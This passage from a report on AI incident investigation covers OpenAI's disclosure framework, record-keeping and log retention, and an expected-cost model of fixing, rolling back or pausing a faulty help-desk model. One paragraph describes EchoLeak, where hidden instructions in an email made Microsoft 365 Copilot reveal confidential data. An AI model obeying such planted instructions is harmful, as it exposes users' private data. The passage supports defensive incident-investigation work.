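The framework encourages OpenAI to disclose cases even when it is unsure how much they matter, so not knowing the cause is no longer a good reason to withhold them. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from a combination of weak security controls and models that had improved faster than expected. That helps to explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the incidents, but doesn't identify what in training produced the behaviour.

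The framework probably would not have brought the wiki incident to light much sooner. A case involving somebody else's website could easily have gone onto the slowest track, and the early notice is optional. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's own leaders. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). The framework does publicly commit OpenAI to deadlines, so outsiders can at least notice when the company misses them.

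### The records an investigation needs

A company can meet a reporting deadline and still be unable to explain the failure if it didn't keep the necessary records. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and include its training data and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an important input. Ezell and colleagues use this term without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

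To tell these causes apart, investigators need several kinds of record:

- Activity logs contain every input and output of the model and of the software around it, with times and version numbers. They should include the model's written reasoning where it exists, although this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.
- System documentation describes how developers trained and assembled the agent. A log of changes to the model and harness lets investigators check what was new when the trouble began.
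- Tool records show which tools the agent could use, what it tried to do with them, what they returned and any errors.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. If the lookup system limits how many requests it accepts, the agent sometimes gets nothing back and offers generic advice. Someone who reads only the conversation might blame the model, but they would find the limit in the tool's error log.

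EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't show whether the model failed to recognize the instructions as hostile or recognized them and complied anyway. An outside investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out. The investigator would also need records of the fix to judge whether it was adequate.

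Incident records are often sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend leaving private details out of the initial report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask for them. They also recommend giving investigators of severe incidents secure access to the same version of the model, because they may need to reproduce the failure.

Many companies delete logs too soon for investigators to use them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store none of this data, which protects privacy but can make a full investigation impossible.

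Thirty days is short compared with some searches for a cause. In 2025, Anthropic announced a repair 35 days after its routing fault began. By then, a deployer that kept its own logs for 30 days would have lost the first five days of the fault and every answer from before it, leaving no normal behaviour for comparison.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest a longer default for agents that can do more damage, such as those that make purchases from a user's account. Storage costs and privacy law limit how much a company can keep and for how long. Its lawyers may also object, because detailed records that help engineers find the cause can help a customer prove negligence.

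## Comparing the responses by expected cost

A simple model can put the responses on a common scale. Suppose the help desk that approves refunds it should refuse belongs to a large retailer, and the fault costs $50,000 a day in wrongful refunds, complaints and staff time. All the figures in the retailer's case are invented for illustration.

### Guessing or diagnosing first

Each attempt at a fix takes t days and works with probability q. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The team always makes at least one, and with probability 1 − q it fails and leaves the team where it started:

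N = 1 + (1 − q)N

Solving this gives N = 1/q, so the expected time to a working fix is t/q.

Suppose an attempted fix takes five days and a diagnosis takes six. Suppose also that a fix works 30% of the time when it is a guess and 80% of the time when it follows a diagnosis.

- Guessing takes 5/0.3 = 16.7 days on average and costs about $833,000.
- Diagnosing first takes 6 + 5/0.8 = 12.25 days and costs about $613,000.

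More generally, if the diagnosis takes d days, diagnosing first is quicker when d + t/q₁ is less than t/q₀, where q₀ is the chance that a guess works and q₁ is the chance after a diagnosis. Rearranging gives the break-even:

d < t(1/q₀ − 1/q₁)

Here that is 5 × (3.33 − 1.25), or about 10.4 days. The formula omits the daily harm because the retailer incurs it at the same rate either way.

The result depends heavily on how often the guesses work. If they worked half the time, the break-even would fall to 3.75 days and the six-day diagnosis would not be worth the delay. A diagnosis can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's Codex squad looked for a single large cause. If the search succeeds with probability s and the team otherwise goes back to guessing, the original break-even is multiplied by s, so a six-day search needs at least a 58% chance of success to be worthwhile.

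Guessing can also look better than it is. With the original numbers, a guessing team would finish before a diagnosing team about 54% of the time, because it can make two attempts by day 10 and the diagnosing team can't finish before day 11. Guessing still costs more on average because it sometimes takes much longer. A guessing team has about a 12% chance of having no fix after 30 days, compared with less than 0.2% for a diagnosing team. A team that has guessed right in two or three incidents could easily conclude that diagnosis is a waste of time.

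A company would struggle to correct that impression from its own records. The guessing time has a standard deviation of about 14 days, so ten incidents of each kind would not reliably reveal a difference of 4.4 days. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to argue that the average time to recovery is poorly suited to decisions about incidents. Nash's *Tales from the VOID* (2022) also found the average unreliable, using nearly 2,000 public reports from 660 organizations.

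### Rolling back, pausing or accepting the flaw

Suppose a rollback costs $100,000, plus $20,000 a day in lost benefit because the older model handles fewer requests. Rolling back immediately and then diagnosing costs $100,000 + 12.25 days × $20,000, or about $345,000. The rollback saves a net $30,000 a day, so it pays for itself if the repair takes longer than 3.3 days.

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) makes the same case for ordinary software. The most expensive part of an outage is the time when users can see it, and building a tool that helps in many kinds of outage is far easier than finding causes faster. Mace also warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and learn otherwise during an outage. In the retailer's case, a rollback is still worth trying if it has at least a 27% chance of working, provided that a failed one does no further damage. The failed rollback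 at Knight Capital did cause further damage.

Rolling back stops being worthwhile if the old version causes more than about $21,800 of harm a day. For example, if the older help desk model also causes $30,000 of harm a day, rolling back and diagnosing costs about $713,000, which is more than leaving the faulty model in place during the search.

A good rollback also makes faster diagnosis less valuable. Cutting the search from six days to one saves $250,000 if the faulty model stays in service, but only $100,000 if the retailer has already rolled back. The rollback alone saves about $268,000. Based on these numbers, a retailer without a working rollback should probably build one before it buys better diagnostic tools.

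Pausing the product removes all the harm and all the benefit. If the help desk is worth $120,000 a day, switching it off during the diagnosis and repair costs $1.47 million. Pausing makes sense only if the fault does more than $120,000 of harm a day, however long the repair takes. Some harms are hard to express in dollars. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running reliable services, compares a contacts app that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, it recommends taking the whole service down while engineers debug it.

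Adding the option of accepting the fault to this comparison requires the team's daily cost and an end date. Suppose the team costs $10,000 a day and a new model will replace this one in 90 days. If the fault does h dollars of harm a day, accepting it costs 90h, while diagnosing and repairing it costs 12.25 × (h + $10,000). Accepting is cheaper when h is below about $1,600. At $500 a day, it costs $45,000, compared with about $129,000 for the repair. A written risk acceptance could use such a threshold as its limit. The calculation assumes that the new model won't have the fault, but a replacement can inherit one, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

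Google does a similar calculation for a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% of requests would be worth $900, so the improvement should cost no more than that. The example assumes that every failed request costs the same. That is less plausible for a help desk, where one wrong answer may cost nothing and another $5,000.

### Cheap guesses and failures nobody notices

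If the retailer can write and test a new line in the system prompt in half a day, guessing takes 1.7 days on average and costs about $83,000. The break-even time for diagnosis then falls to about one day, so the team should start by trying fixes.

That assumes the team sees immediately whether a fix has worked. Suppose instead that each failed fix goes unnoticed for u days. The expected number of failures before a success is (1 − q)/q, so the expected time becomes t/q + u(1 − q)/q, and the break-even becomes:

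d < (t + u)(1/q₀ − 1/q₁)

If each attempt takes five days and the team takes ten days to notice a failed one, guessing takes 40 days on average and the break-even rises to about 31 days. When a failed attempt goes unnoticed, the team also puts a faulty model back into service and has to roll back again.

| What changes from the original numbers | Guess until a fix works | Diagnose, then fix | Roll back, diagnose, then fix |
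|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $833,000 | $613,000 | $345,000 |
| The old version does $30,000 of harm a day | $833,000 | $613,000 | $713,000 |
| An attempt takes half a day | $83,000 | $331,000 | $233,000 |
| A failed fix goes unnoticed for ten days | $2,000,000 | $738,000 | $495,000 |
| An attempt takes half a day, but a failed one goes unnoticed for ten days | $1,250,000 | $456,000 | $383,000 |

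The half-day prompt change has the lowest expected cost if the team can see the result the same day, and the highest if it can't. Silent failures like those in Paul and Nandy's incidents often take days to detect. The delay can be much longer for a rare fault, because the rule of three requires many clean trials.

Google is automating responses to failures where the effect of an action is quickly visible. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) defines the highest level of automation as an agent that checks the effect of each action, tries another if the first didn't help, and rolls back if it made things worse. This suits an overloaded server, whose error rate shows within minutes whether an action worked. It suits the help desk less well, because a wrongful refund looks much like a proper one. Google also has agents that gather evidence about an alert before it reaches an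 engineer. They typically finish within about two minutes, so the diagnosis is almost always worth the delay.

### Learning from failed attempts

The model treats attempts as independent, so the tenth guess is as likely to work as the first. But teams usually try their best idea first. Suppose the first guess has a 60% chance of working and each later one has a 10% chance. Guessing until something works would then take 25 days on average, diagnosing immediately would still take 12.25, and trying the first idea once before diagnosing would take 9.9.

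When a fix fails, teams can also rule out the cause it was meant to address. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) analyse a broken device, such as a printer, that has exactly one faulty component. They show that if the troubleshooter can only repair parts and check whether the device works, the plan with the lowest expected cost starts with the repair that has the highest ratio of probability of success to cost.

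Suppose the help desk's fault has three possible causes, and the team measures cost in days:

| Repair | Chance that it is the right one | Days | Chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a prompt line | 20% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Restore a harness setting | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Retrain the model | 50% | 10 | 0.05 |

Trying them in this order takes 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.3 days on average. Starting with retraining, the most likely repair, would take an average of 10.6 days.

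Breese and Heckerman compare such a plan with one that begins with an observation, adding the observation's cost to the average cost of the repairs that would follow each possible result. A perfect test would let the help desk's team go straight to the right repair, which would take 5.4 days on average. The test would therefore save at most 0.9 days of delay on average, far less than the 10.4 days in the first model. The quick repairs already provide much of the information a diagnosis would, because each one that fails rules out a cause.

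That advantage holds only when there is a single fault. When faults overlap, as Anthropic's did, a team may rule out a real cause and undo a good repair. Breese and Heckerman also assume that earlier repairs don't change the cost of later ones. But retraining a model may introduce new faults, which makes the next diagnosis harder.

The assumption of constant harm is also unrealistic. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 grew during August, so a delay at the end of the month did far more damage than one at the start. When harm is growing, an early rollback is worth more than the constant-harm estimate. Other faults disappear without help. In nearly half of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied at Microsoft, engineers only monitored the problem, so a $100,000 rollback might have prevented very little harm.

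### Published cost figures

There is no sound published estimate of the typical cost of an unexplained AI failure, a rollback or a failed fix. Alfi and Cone (2026) state in *Mapping the unknown*, an Oxford Economics article, that nobody knows the true financial impact of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. They propose a way to classify incidents and their costs in the US financial sector, but have not yet tested it with people who work there.

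The nearest survey figures are for data centers. In Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), 94 respondents estimated the total cost of an outage, including lost opportunities and reputation. Of these, 43% put it under $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% above $1 million. These figures can't be used to estimate the harm in the retailer's case. Power problems were the leading cause of the respondents' most recent serious outages, and a data center that loses power visibly stops working, while a faulty model may keep answering.

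Insurers would normally have better data because they see their customers' losses. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from AI agents is unpriced within ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks and professional errors. They want insurers to build a shared database of incidents. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risk, so they have an interest in a larger market, although their finding that the risk is unpriced also reflects poorly on the industry.

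*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task an agent performs by its actions and the assets it could damage. Under its rule, an organization should step in when the expected loss avoided at least equals the extra cost. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $50,000, a $20 review that would prevent this is worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of $50.

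In a simulation, the researchers' method reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. But there is not yet a history of settled insurance claims for AI agents, so they had to assume how large the losses would be. The result shows that the method can recover losses generated by the researchers' own rules, which is much easier than predicting real claims.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides a rough measure of what users lose when an AI service is unavailable. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the public activity of 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal. Italian developers' output, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell 6.4% relative to the others. An earlier study that compared only the four days before and after the start of the ban found no significant overall effect. Developers rely on AI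 far more in 2026, so the loss would probably be larger now.

Wu's registry of AI outages provides newer evidence from automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to about two thirds of its usual level. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day, while programs already in use kept trading. Some of the work was therefore delayed rather than lost, so a company may overstate the cost of a pause if it multiplies its normal daily benefit by the number of days. Wu measured output rather than money, so the study doesn't provide the daily dollar figure the retailer needs, whether $20,000 or $120,000.
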